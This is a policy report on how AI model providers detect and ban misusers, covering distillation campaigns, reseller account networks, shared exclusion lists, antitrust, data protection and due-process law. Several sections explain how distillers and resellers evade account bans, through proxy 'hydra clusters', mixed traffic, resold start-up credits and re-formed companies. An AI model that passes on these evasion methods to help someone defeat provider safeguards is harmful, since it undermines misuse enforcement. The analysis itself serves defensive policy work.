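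In late 2025, Anthropic was closing about 24,000 accounts every three days. The accounts in the three campaigns would have been hard to notice among so many, though they may have mattered more than almost all the others.

Anthropic did not publish the records behind its conclusions, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these laboratories and has long supported limits on AI chip exports to China. But its account fits what other companies have reported. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites similar campaigns by Chinese developers that OpenAI has described, and one with over 100,000 prompts that Google has described without saying who ran it.

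Anthropic's regional rules already barred all three laboratories, so adding them to an exclusion list would not have changed whom it was willing to serve. Anthropic needed to link each account to the laboratory using it, and it did so based on how the accounts behaved.

Some methods leave much less activity to detect. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a November Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. At the average rate per account in the three campaigns Anthropic reported, eight accounts could have collected those 5,000 answers.

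Reuters also found companies building software to automate such work and hiring specialists to prepare the training material. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was that one expensive query could be used repeatedly. Chinese military researchers have also trained systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to an earlier Reuters review published by AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

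The researchers did much of this openly, naming the American models in their own publications. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, and its documents do not show how each team got access. But they suggest that an evader with a well-chosen set of questions needs far fewer accounts than MiniMax used. Closing an account does not take back the answers already collected through it. If a laboratory then publishes the weights of a model trained on those answers, other developers can distill that model without contacting the American provider.

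### The market in resold accounts

The three laboratories had help opening the 24,000 accounts. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories buy access from proxy services that run what it calls "hydra clusters", large networks of fraudulent accounts spread over Anthropic's own API and several cloud platforms. When Anthropic closes one account, the service replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

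Chinese users call such services transfer stations. They exist mainly because many ordinary people in China want American models, and the laboratories' traffic is easier to hide among these users' traffic. CNAS found that the biggest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 sales. Another transfer station, CloseAI, advertises itself as the largest in Asia for businesses and lists a "ban cost" from providers' enforcement among its operating expenses.

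CNAS sorts the evidence available to a provider into four kinds of signal.

| Signal | What a provider can compare | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Email address, payment card, age of the account | The account belongs on paper to somebody else |
| Network | Internet address, and whether it fits the customer's stated country | The reseller's traffic comes from places that honest customers also use |
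| Behaviour | Timing, volume, repeated patterns across accounts | The reseller mixes in other customers' requests |
| Prompts | What the requests ask for | Each request may look harmless by itself |

The prompts are the one thing a reseller cannot hide, because the model has to receive them to answer. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst, which anyone might write. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A provider that sees only a tenth of those requests, because the rest went through other companies, may never notice the pattern.

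Cloud platforms make this problem worse. Amazon promises customers that it will not share their prompts with the companies that made the models, so Anthropic may not see the requests that reach Claude through Amazon. Amazon can see them, but CNAS argues it has less reason to look, since cloud companies earn money from offering every popular model and host open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

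There is an English-language market as well. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found more than half a dozen services advertising access to AI models on underground forums and messaging apps in 2026, usually at 70 to 90 percent below the normal price. One that resold Claude had accidentally exposed its user count, which was 881, and a similar service also had fewer than a thousand users. These businesses are small compared with the Chinese ones.

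Some resellers sell access stolen from legitimate customers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen login credentials for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The service's customers used it to make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The defendants Microsoft named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Abuse through stolen credentials appears under the name of an innocent company, much as it would if an outsider had stolen the Larkfield employee's password, so a provider that put the account holder on a shared list would be listing the victim.

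Buyers take risks too. A reseller can read all of a buyer's prompts, and Okta warns that resellers may leak or sell them. A reseller may also advertise an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Buyers with confidential work therefore have a reason to avoid these services, even when resold access is much cheaper.

### What evasion costs

Registering a company in Britain or an American state usually costs no more than a few hundred dollars in fees and takes a few days. Moving a business into the new company is harder. It needs a bank account, and the bank will ask who owns it. It also has to transfer equipment and contracts and tell customers where the business has gone, which gives investigators the same information. THE.Hosting, for example, announced its takeover of PQ.Hosting on a public website.

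A person who misuses a model has no customers to inform or equipment to move, and can open another account in minutes, sometimes with free credit from the provider. Okta found a reseller that used the $100 credit Amazon gave new cloud customers, which could be spent on AI models, and charged buyers 5 to 15 percent of the official price. At those prices, $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15, so the reseller makes a profit as long as each new account costs it less than that, even if the account is closed when the credit runs out.

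Providers could aim for a sign-up check that adds $20 to the cost of every fraudulent account, which would make reselling that credit unprofitable. Withdrawing the credit would have the same effect, but providers would lose a way of attracting honest customers.

Anthropic offers approved start-ups larger credits, between $25,000 and $100,000, according to Okta. Resold at the same 5 to 15 percent of face value, even $25,000 in credits would bring in $1,250 to $3,750, enough to pay for registering a company and setting up a plausible website. One of the services that Okta examined attributed its low prices to start-up credits. Anthropic has named start-up programmes, educational accounts and security research programmes as the routes that fraudsters exploit most, and has tightened its checks on all of them.

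An AI laboratory can afford to pay much more for accounts than a reseller of cheap access can. Adding $20 to the price of each of 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000, far less than the cost of training a competitive model. CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens of example answers in one stage of training its R1 model. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest why a laboratory would keep paying for accounts after a ban.

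### Measures that raise the cost

If every account required an identity document and a matching face, a network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people, which is a much bigger obstacle than a fee. But a reseller can pay people to lend their identities, and a laboratory can use its employees' genuine documents. The check also covers only the person who opens the account. A company may verify one administrator and then send requests for thousands of people, so strict checks on individuals could push evaders towards a smaller number of business accounts.

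Okta recommends that sign-up require a passkey, a login credential stored on the user's device that a fraudster can't easily copy or create in bulk. It has not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. That is weak evidence that passkeys deter fraud, because Okta sells the technology and fraudsters may not have needed to deal with it yet. Okta accepts that passkeys would not stop a determined person from opening one account.

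Providers can sometimes detect the simplest fraud without checking anyone's identity. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts over three years at an AI video company with a free trial, and they came from 251 internet addresses, an average of about 420 each. More careful operators route their traffic through home internet connections, and a provider that blocked those would also block the households they belong to.

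A payment card used on several accounts links them, as it did with DeepSeek's. A card is harder to replace than an email address because banks normally check a person's identity before issuing one. Buying through a reseller breaks the link because the provider sees only how the reseller pays. The services Okta describes accept cryptocurrency from their customers, and many ask for no personal information.

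OpenAI requires approval for services that resell direct access, which puts pressure on companies that want to operate openly. Model routers such as OpenRouter often have information about customers that the model's developer lacks, but CNAS pointed out in June 2026 that they had no obligation to share it. A service that must investigate violations to keep its approval has a reason to use that information.

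The transfer stations never asked for approval, so they have none to revoke. CNAS says such operators dissolve and re-form under new names faster than providers can close their accounts, as Stark and Garantex did. It proposes that once the government lists an intermediary, American companies should look harder at any new one that shares its staff, payment channels or infrastructure, which resembles the FAR's test for affiliates. This would have exposed THE.Hosting, which shared a contact address with its predecessor, but operators who knew of the proposal would take more care to hide such links.

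Providers can also make access harder to pass on. Most software connects to a model with an API key, a long password that works until somebody cancels it. Okta advises replacing these keys with credentials that expire quickly, so that a stolen or resold copy soon stops working. This helps more against thieves than against a reseller who controls the account and can issue new credentials.

Several countries require companies to report their beneficial owners. A register of these owners could help a provider decide whether an unfamiliar firm applying for start-up credits belongs to a laboratory the provider has banned, or to a reseller whose last company it cut off.

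The United States has largely given up on this approach. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies that register to do business there must still report, but they don't have to name American owners. Someone who wants to hide behind a company can therefore form it in Delaware without reporting its owners to FinCEN.

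An AI provider could not have searched that register anyway, because the law opened it only to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to banks. The narrowing mainly hurts investigators who might trace a reseller's owners after a provider reports the reseller. In the EU, the Court of Justice ended general public access to ownership registers in November 2022 on privacy grounds, so a provider there may have to show a legitimate interest before it can search one.

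Britain's register is free and open to everyone, and Stark Industries was a British company. This did not prevent Stark from working as a front for PQ.Hosting, because for most of its history the register relied on what companies declared about themselves. Britain began requiring directors and major owners to verify their identities in November 2025, after Stark had moved on. Even when its entries are accurate, the register covers only people with more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or some other significant control. If five partners each held a fifth, none would appear unless someone could show that one of them was in charge.

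## Sharing exclusion lists between organisations

A user banned by one frontier model provider can usually sign up with another, without a false identity or a reseller. If Anthropic bans someone for writing ransomware, he can open an account with OpenAI or Google the same afternoon, under his own name and with the same payment card, and neither company will have a record of what he did.

British companies share a fraud database run by Cifas, a not-for-profit organisation. Cifas justifies this sharing in its *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* by arguing that fraudsters typically work across industries and target any organisation where they find a weakness.

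If the first provider shares what it knows, the second can act before the harm occurs. Providers can also combine evidence that is weak on its own, such as the scattered requests of the distillation networks. Sharing helps much less against someone who changes all his details or moves to an open-weight model.

### The development banks' agreement

The World Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the African, Asian and Inter-American development banks signed their cross-debarment agreement on 9 April 2010. Robert Zoellick, then president of the World Bank, described the message as "steal and cheat from one, get punished by all", according to the anti-bribery law blog FCPA Professor (2010).

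The five development banks agreed on minimum standards before they agreed to enforce one another's debarments. The World Bank's *Agreement for Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions* (2010) requires each bank to separate its investigators from its decision-makers, notify the accused and let them respond, and find that misconduct was more likely than not before debarring anyone. All five use the same definitions of fraud, corruption, coercion and collusion.

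A debarment qualifies for enforcement by the other banks only if:

- the bank found at least one of those four practices;
- the bank made the decision public;
- the initial period is longer than one year;
- the decision came after the agreement took effect for that bank;
- the bank decided within ten years of the misconduct; and
- the bank was not simply recognising a decision by a national or other international body.

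The last condition stops a finding from being copied from list to list until nobody knows who examined the evidence. The World Bank can debar a firm for obstructing its investigators, but obstruction is not one of the four shared practices, so under the 2010 text a debarment for obstruction alone would not extend to the other signatories.

The bank that made the decision sends the others the debarred party's name, the practice that led to the debarment and its terms. The other banks must then enforce the debarment as soon as practicable, without examining the case again, and only the original bank can change the debarment's length. A bank may opt out if enforcement would conflict with its "legal or other institutional considerations", but it must tell the others.

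The European Investment Bank hosted the signing but did not join. According to EBRD (2010), its president said that the bank would look for a way to join within EU law and would meanwhile take the other banks' decisions into account.

In the agreement's first two years, the banks cross-debarred 111 firms and individuals, according to Devex's *Anti-corruption 101* (2012). The number is small largely because each case had gone through a full sanctions process. But according to Mayer Brown's *Multilateral Development Bank Sanctions* (2025), enforcement risk now extends beyond the firm that paid the bribe to sponsors, investors and affiliates across a corporate group.

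### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

Merchants accept card payments through an acquirer, a bank or payment company that processes the payments. Acquirers compete for merchants, so a dishonest merchant dropped by one could sign up with another. Mastercard therefore requires every acquirer to use a database called MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants, now officially MATCH Pro).

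Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), an acquirer that decides to drop a merchant must add it to the MATCH list within five calendar days if it has "reason to believe" that one of the grounds for listing applies. The same duty applies when the merchant ends the relationship, so a merchant can't avoid the list by leaving first. Mastercard can fine acquirers that fail to report.

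Each entry has a reason code, and some codes have numerical thresholds. Mastercard's code for excessive chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a cardholder disputes them, requires a rate above 1.5 percent over three months and at least $5,000 in total. The code for illegal transactions has no threshold. A merchant can also end up on the list because it is insolvent or because thieves stole card data from it. A separate code covers identity theft, where a criminal opened the merchant account in somebody else's name.

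Other acquirers can see a new entry in real time, according to Mastercard's *MATCH Pro*. They must search the database before signing a merchant. A single shared detail, such as an owner's phone number or email address, produces a possible match. Names that sound alike, such as Lee and Leigh, also produce one.

MATCH also checks new listings against past inquiries, so if one acquirer checks and signs a merchant in March and another lists it in June, the first gets an alert. AI providers would need something similar, because a misuser may already have accounts with several providers when one of them bans the misuser.

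Mastercard lets each acquirer decide whether to accept a listed merchant. But many acquirers refuse every listed merchant, whatever the reason code, according to *Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro* (2025), an article in the payments trade magazine The Green Sheet. Listed merchants that do find an acquirer pay much higher rates.

An entry on Mastercard's list lasts five years. It can be removed earlier only if the acquirer reports that it made the entry in error, or if a merchant listed for poor data security proves that it now meets the standard. A merchant listed for fraud cannot get its entry removed early by replacing its managers, whereas the World Bank would count that change in its favour.

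A merchant that disputes its entry has to write to the acquirer that made it. The acquirer must now reply within 30 days, but it is reviewing its own decision. The Green Sheet's *From MATCH to MATCH Pro* (2025) describes a processor that froze two accounts by mistake, admitted this and reopened them, but left both merchant listings in place until someone documented the discrepancy. Another acquirer dropped a merchant over a public controversy but listed it for fraud. These examples come from lawyers who handle such disputes, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

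### The Cifas fraud database

Cifas members, which include banks and building societies, file cases of fraud in the National Fraud Database and can search the cases that others file. Under Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles*, a member filing a case needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime, and clear, relevant and rigorous evidence. The conduct must fit one of the defined case types, and the member must normally have refused or withdrawn a product because of the fraud.

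The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, applies this standard when customers complain. Its decision *DRN-6276164*, about the bank TSB, explains that the evidence must be good enough for the bank to report the conduct confidently to the police. The bank should not list a customer who took part unwittingly. However, another decision, *DRN-3619227*, confirms that a member does not need a conviction, or even proof of fraud, to list someone.

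Cifas members made more than 444,000 filings in 2025, the most in any year, according to Gherson's *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud* (2026). The total includes victims of identity theft as well as people accused of fraud. Members file victims' details so that others will take extra care with applications in their names, and Cifas requires members to mark victims clearly.

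A Cifas member that finds an entry about an applicant "must not simply reject" them and has to investigate further, according to Cifas' *Information for Consumers*. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3674542* describes a firm that did this properly. It contacted the company that filed the entry, confirmed the information was accurate, refused the application and told the applicant it had relied on Cifas.

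That safeguard has weakened. In a post published by Cifas (2018), Nick White, an analyst at a fraud-software company, welcomed a rule change that let members decline applicants automatically on the basis of the database. He thought it would free staff from reviewing cases that members had already judged to be high-risk. Cifas's current notices for members' customers also allow for automated decisions. Such decisions are hard to reconcile with a duty to investigate, unless the software itself investigates each case.

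People may not know that a member organisation has recorded them on a shared list. In the Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN-5142306*, Mr R applied for a mortgage with Principality Building Society. Principality refused it and reported to Cifas that he might have supplied altered documents, but did not tell him about the report. He found out when his current account provider gave him notice that it was closing the account.

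A Cifas entry can last six years. Someone who disputes it complains first to the member that filed it, then to Cifas, and can also go to the ombudsman or the data protection regulator. In *DRN-5946650*, Rippengale (2025) ordered Santander to remove an entry that had made it difficult for a customer to remortgage, and to pay the customer £200.

Cifas also runs an Intelligence Service for suspicions that don't meet the standard of proof. Members may investigate someone because of a report, but may not refuse them on that basis. Cifas normally keeps this information for no more than 18 months. Members with enough evidence for a full entry must file one instead of relying on the Intelligence Service.

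### What AI companies share

AI companies share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: vulnerabilities, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards; threats; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help make biological weapons.

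Information about misusers would most naturally fall into the Forum's "threats" category, but the Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. This definition probably covers a laboratory that runs thousands of fraudulent accounts, but it is less clear whether it covers a paying customer who uses a chatbot to write scam emails.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may share information about potential threat actors, according to its *Progress Update* (2026). The Forum's *Privacy Notice* describes most shared information as technical but allows limited personal data, which can include online identifiers, prompts, the model's answers and the times of suspected misuse.

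The six companies that share information are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They may use it only for nine safety and security purposes, including profiling threat actors and detecting misuse. These purposes don't include refusing a named customer, though a provider could presumably feed a shared internet address into its detection system and ban any users it flagged.

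No public evidence shows that AI providers keep a shared list of banned customers. The Forum has described the kinds of information members exchange, but has not mentioned such a list, any duty to report bans, or a way for users to dispute what one member told another. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation. This shows that they cooperate against particular misusers, but not that they refuse to serve the same ones.

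OpenAI comes closer by requiring that a user banned from one approved service be unable to move to another, but the requirement applies only to services that resell OpenAI's own models.

AI providers also have no equivalent of Mastercard. Acquirers report to MATCH because Mastercard controls a payment network they can't do without and can fine them. The Forum relies on a voluntary agreement. It plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, but until that works, a banned user can go to a non-member provider.

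### Antitrust law

An American company can generally refuse a customer for almost any reason, but competitors that agree to refuse the same customer may be running a group boycott. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some boycotts almost automatically, especially when powerful firms combine to shut out a rival. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

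The Supreme Court considered something similar to a shared list in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers had exchanged information about builders who ordered more cement than their contracts justified, and about customers who were behind on their bills. The Court allowed this because the government had not shown that the companies agreed on how to treat these customers, rather than each deciding for itself.

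On that reasoning, a list that only records what users did is much safer than one that requires providers to refuse them. Mastercard's list is the safer kind, because its rules let acquirers accept listed merchants. But if every provider refuses everyone on the list anyway, a court might infer an agreement to do so.

The grounds for listing matter too. Few judges would object to competitors warning each other about a ransomware gang, but sharing accusations of distillation is harder to defend. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all refused a start-up that one of them had accused of distillation, three dominant companies would be shutting out a possible competitor, and the accuser would benefit even if the accusation were wrong.

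In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about a Spanish register of borrowers, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a shared database generally does not restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders can't identify one another through it, and all of them can use it on equal terms. Frontier AI companies would have trouble meeting the first condition, since only a few companies make the leading models.

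Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that narrow cooperation against distillation would probably be lawful under the antitrust rule of reason, but that cautious company lawyers will limit it until the authorities give clearer guidance. It cites an April Bloomberg report that antitrust uncertainty was already limiting what the companies shared. The article's writer works for an organisation that has asked the US antitrust agencies for such guidance. A government list of model attackers, which a House committee backed in April 2026, would avoid part of the problem because officials would choose the names.

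Cybersecurity companies also once worried that sharing information could violate antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators of cyber threats for security purposes.

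This exemption would cover some of what AI providers want to share, such as the address of a server that received stolen passwords. It is a poor basis for sharing a list of banned customers, because Congress specified that the Act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. The exemption may also be temporary, as the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

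### Data protection and credit reporting

European data protection law covers any information about an identifiable person, which can include an email or internet address. Cifas and the Forum both rely on a legal basis called "legitimate interests", and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives fraud prevention as an example of one. But as Chambers (2022) explains in an article on British fraud databases, the organisation must still show that it needs to process the data and that the person's rights don't outweigh its interest. A provider could easily justify warning others about someone seeking help with a nerve agent, but would struggle to justify reporting minor breaches of its own terms.

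Under the GDPR, companies may use data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. An entry accusing a named person of hacking could fall under this rule even without a conviction. Countries differ in what they allow. In the Netherlands, companies that want to share a blacklist of suspected offenders may need a permit from the data protection authority. British law has a provision for members of anti-fraud organisations such as Cifas, but it would not obviously cover a list of people who asked a chatbot about pathogens.

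People also have rights against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing access to one chatbot of several probably isn't significant enough, but losing access to every frontier model at once might be, at least for a programmer whose job depends on them. Sharing a ban could therefore bring it under rules that did not apply to the original decision.

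In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score on which lenders relied heavily. The operator of a shared ban list could also be making automated decisions if organisations relied heavily on the list. Britain has rewritten its rules on automated decisions, and its regulator was consulting on new guidance in March 2026 (ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026)).

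The US Fair Credit Reporting Act may apply to more than credit bureaus. It covers organisations that regularly collect information about consumers' character or reputation and supply it to others deciding whether to do business with those consumers. A non-profit that does this for its members can qualify. The Act generally does not cover a company that reports only its own dealings with a customer, so it probably would not apply to a single warning from Anthropic to OpenAI. It might apply to a central database that pooled bans from six companies.

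The database operator would then owe the same duty of accuracy as TransUnion. It would also have to investigate disputes, usually within 30 days, and drop most negative information after seven years. A provider that refused someone because of an entry would have to tell that person and name the operator. The Act protects only consumers, so a listed company could not rely on it.

### The effect of one mistaken entry

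Separate bans limit the damage from mistakes, because an honest customer wrongly banned by one provider can still use another. Suppose six providers each wrongly ban one in 1,000 honest customers, their mistakes are unrelated, and an honest customer has accounts with all six. That customer's chance of losing every account is one in a billion billion. If the providers share their bans and apply them automatically, any one mistake closes all six accounts, and the chance rises to about 6 in 1,000.

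In practice, providers' mistakes are related. A malware researcher who trips one provider's classifier will probably trip others, so the risk of being excluded by every provider without sharing is higher than in this example. But sharing still makes that outcome much more likely for every honest customer, and it only helps against misusers who would have moved to another provider with recognisable details.

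Anthropic's figures show that it later restored 42,000 of the accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. If it had shared every ban, the other five companies in the Forum would have refused those people until Anthropic corrected the entries. The frozen accounts in the Green Sheet's example show that an organisation can admit a mistake and still forget to correct the entry.

To test the safeguards, suppose that in the hypothetical Larkfield case an outsider did steal the employee's login, but the provider wrongly blamed the firm. The table shows what would happen if AI providers copied each model.

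| | Development banks' model | MATCH model | Cifas model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Larkfield answer before listing? | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| What would other providers do? | Refuse it without reviewing the evidence | Decide for themselves, though many would refuse | Check first, or refuse automatically |
| Who could correct the entry? | The provider that made it | The provider that made it | That provider, then the list's operator and outside bodies |
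| How long could it last? | The term the provider set, over one year | Five years | Six years |

The development banks' model offers the best protection against a wrong listing, because Larkfield could produce its login records before any other provider heard of the case. But it is much too slow for an attack in progress, and few AI providers would be willing to hold such proceedings. It would suit a small number of serious cases involving identifiable companies, after the first provider has temporarily blocked them.

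The MATCH model is fast, but Larkfield would depend almost entirely on the provider that had made the mistake. The identity-theft code would help only if that provider realised someone had stolen the login. Cifas sets a higher standard of proof than MATCH and lets the listed person complain to someone other than the organisation that listed them, though a complaint comes after the damage, as Mr R's case suggests.

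MATCH and Cifas rely on other members to investigate an entry before acting on it, and the evidence suggests this is their weakest safeguard. Many acquirers refuse listed merchants automatically even though Mastercard does not require it, and Cifas changed its rules to allow automatic refusal. AI providers process far more accounts and often earn little from each, so they would have even less reason to investigate.

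A rule like the one for the Cifas Intelligence Service would deal with this better. Providers could share suspicious email addresses, card fingerprints and request patterns, on condition that nobody bans a user because of the shared information alone. The second provider would watch the account more closely and act on what it saw there. Larkfield would face extra scrutiny but would keep its other accounts. This also fits antitrust law better, because each provider makes its own decision.

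The drawback is that a real attacker gets some use out of the second provider before it reacts. That is tolerable for spam and most fraud but not for help with biological weapons, where a temporary block based on another provider's warning seems reasonable, provided that the second provider reviews the case itself within days.

Providers would still make mistakes, and someone outside the company would need the power to correct those it refused to admit. Santander removed its customer's entry because the Financial Ombudsman Service had the power to order it. That service deals with financial firms, so it could not do the same for someone whom an AI provider had wrongly reported to its competitors.

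## Notice, reasons and the right to challenge a listing

Principality could put Mr R on the Cifas database without telling him. A government agency usually has to notify the people it lists, because the US Constitution forbids it to take away liberty or property "without due process of law". European law gives listed people a right to be heard and to go to court. Private companies have no such general duty. A banned user's rights against an AI provider depend on the contract and a few statutes.

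### Due process in debarment cases

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

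Lin's order protects Anthropic from the President's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, but the designation under the 2018 Act still keeps Claude out of Pentagon work. The government conceded during the California case that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

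American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone using a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that officials should have given him a hearing before they stopped paying. The Court weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
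- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

Eldridge lost, because such cases turn mostly on written medical reports, he could answer them in writing, and he would get a hearing later.

The test applies only if the government has taken something the law protects. Damage to reputation alone is not enough, but an official stigma combined with the loss of a legal right is. Lawyers call this "stigma-plus". In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding sales to a woman he considered an excessive drinker. The notices worked like a small exclusion list, and the Supreme Court held that he should have given her notice and a hearing first.

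No company has a right to a government contract, so agencies once debarred firms more or less as they liked. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ended this practice in *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964). A branch of the Agriculture Department had barred a trading company for five years over alleged misuse of inspection certificates, without published rules or a hearing. The court held that companies still have a right not to be shut out arbitrarily. The agency had to publish standards, bring specific charges, let the company present evidence and question witnesses, and issue written findings.

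*Old Dominion Dairy* (1980) extended this to firms that an agency excludes without formally debarring them. The dairy supplied American military bases overseas. Contracting officers turned it down for new contracts because auditors had questioned its integrity, and it learned the reason only afterwards. The D.C. Circuit held that when such charges effectively bar a firm from government work, the government must tell the firm about them as soon as possible and let it respond before acting. The court did not require a full hearing, and a letter and a reply would have put almost no burden on the military.

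The Federal Acquisition Regulation now sets out the steps.

1. The agency sends a notice proposing debarment, with reasons specific enough for the contractor to answer.
2. The contractor has 30 days to reply, in writing or in person, with or without a lawyer.
3. If the case doesn't rest on a conviction or civil judgment, and the reply raises a genuine dispute about important facts, the agency must hold a fact-finding proceeding. The contractor can call witnesses and question the agency's.
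4. The official normally decides within 30 working days of the record closing and sends the contractor the reasons.

Larkfield, the hypothetical software firm whose account someone used to attack hospitals, could use the fact-finding to dispute that its employee carried out the attack. It could present its own login records and question whoever traced the attack to him. If the agency had suspended the firm first, prosecutors could block the fact-finding on the ground that it would harm a criminal case.

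### Secret evidence and judicial deference

In national security cases, agencies often rely on evidence they don't want to disclose. American courts have settled on a compromise in which a listed party should see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it, while the judge may review the classified evidence in private.

The Ralls Corporation, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviewed the purchase, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit would not review the President's judgment about the security risk, but it held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and an opportunity to rebut it.

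In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the Mathews test to a sanctions listing. OFAC had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity linked to a Saudi foundation and later designated it for supporting terrorism, without telling it all the reasons in time for it to respond. The court held that OFAC should have given fuller notice and made its use of classified evidence fairer, for instance by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. But the charity stayed on the list because the judges thought the evidence was strong enough that better notice would not have changed the outcome.

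Chinese companies won two similar rulings in August 2026 against the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", which cuts listed companies off from some federal contracts, grants and loans. Hesai, which makes laser sensors, sued over its 2024 listing. According to 凤凰网's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026), a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel found that the Pentagon had given Hesai no advance notice, no unclassified evidence and no meaningful chance to respond. Unlike the judges in the charity's case, the panel refused to assume that a response would have made no difference, but it left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsiders. The drone maker DJI, which won the other ruling, also stays listed while a judge examines the classified evidence against it for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

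A company can win its case and see little immediate benefit, because courts find it easier to order an agency to repeat a procedure than to tell it that a company is safe. Courts ask whether the agency's record reasonably supports its decision, not whether they would have made the same one, and they defer further when the decision concerns national security.

Courts do not always defer, though. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier version of the same programme, partly because a Chinese ministry had given its founder an award. A federal judge found the evidence far too weak and blocked the listing in March, and the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi in May. More recently, a judge barred the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec while the company's lawsuit continues (肖, 2026, *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展*).

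### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, challenged his listing in both Europe and the United States. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put him on its list of Al-Qaida supporters. The EU applied the list automatically and froze his assets, and nobody told him why.

In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU courts must fully review such measures, even when the EU is only carrying out a Security Council decision. It annulled the freeze because the EU had given Kadi no reasons and no way to defend himself, but allowed the EU three months to fix the procedure. The European Commission sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again.

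The Court ruled on the new listing in 2013 and this time examined the evidence. EU authorities must show that at least one of their reasons has a sufficiently solid factual basis. They can withhold secret material from the listed person, but if they also withhold it from the judges, the judges decide without it. None of the allegations against Kadi justified his listing, mostly because the authorities had produced no evidence to support them.

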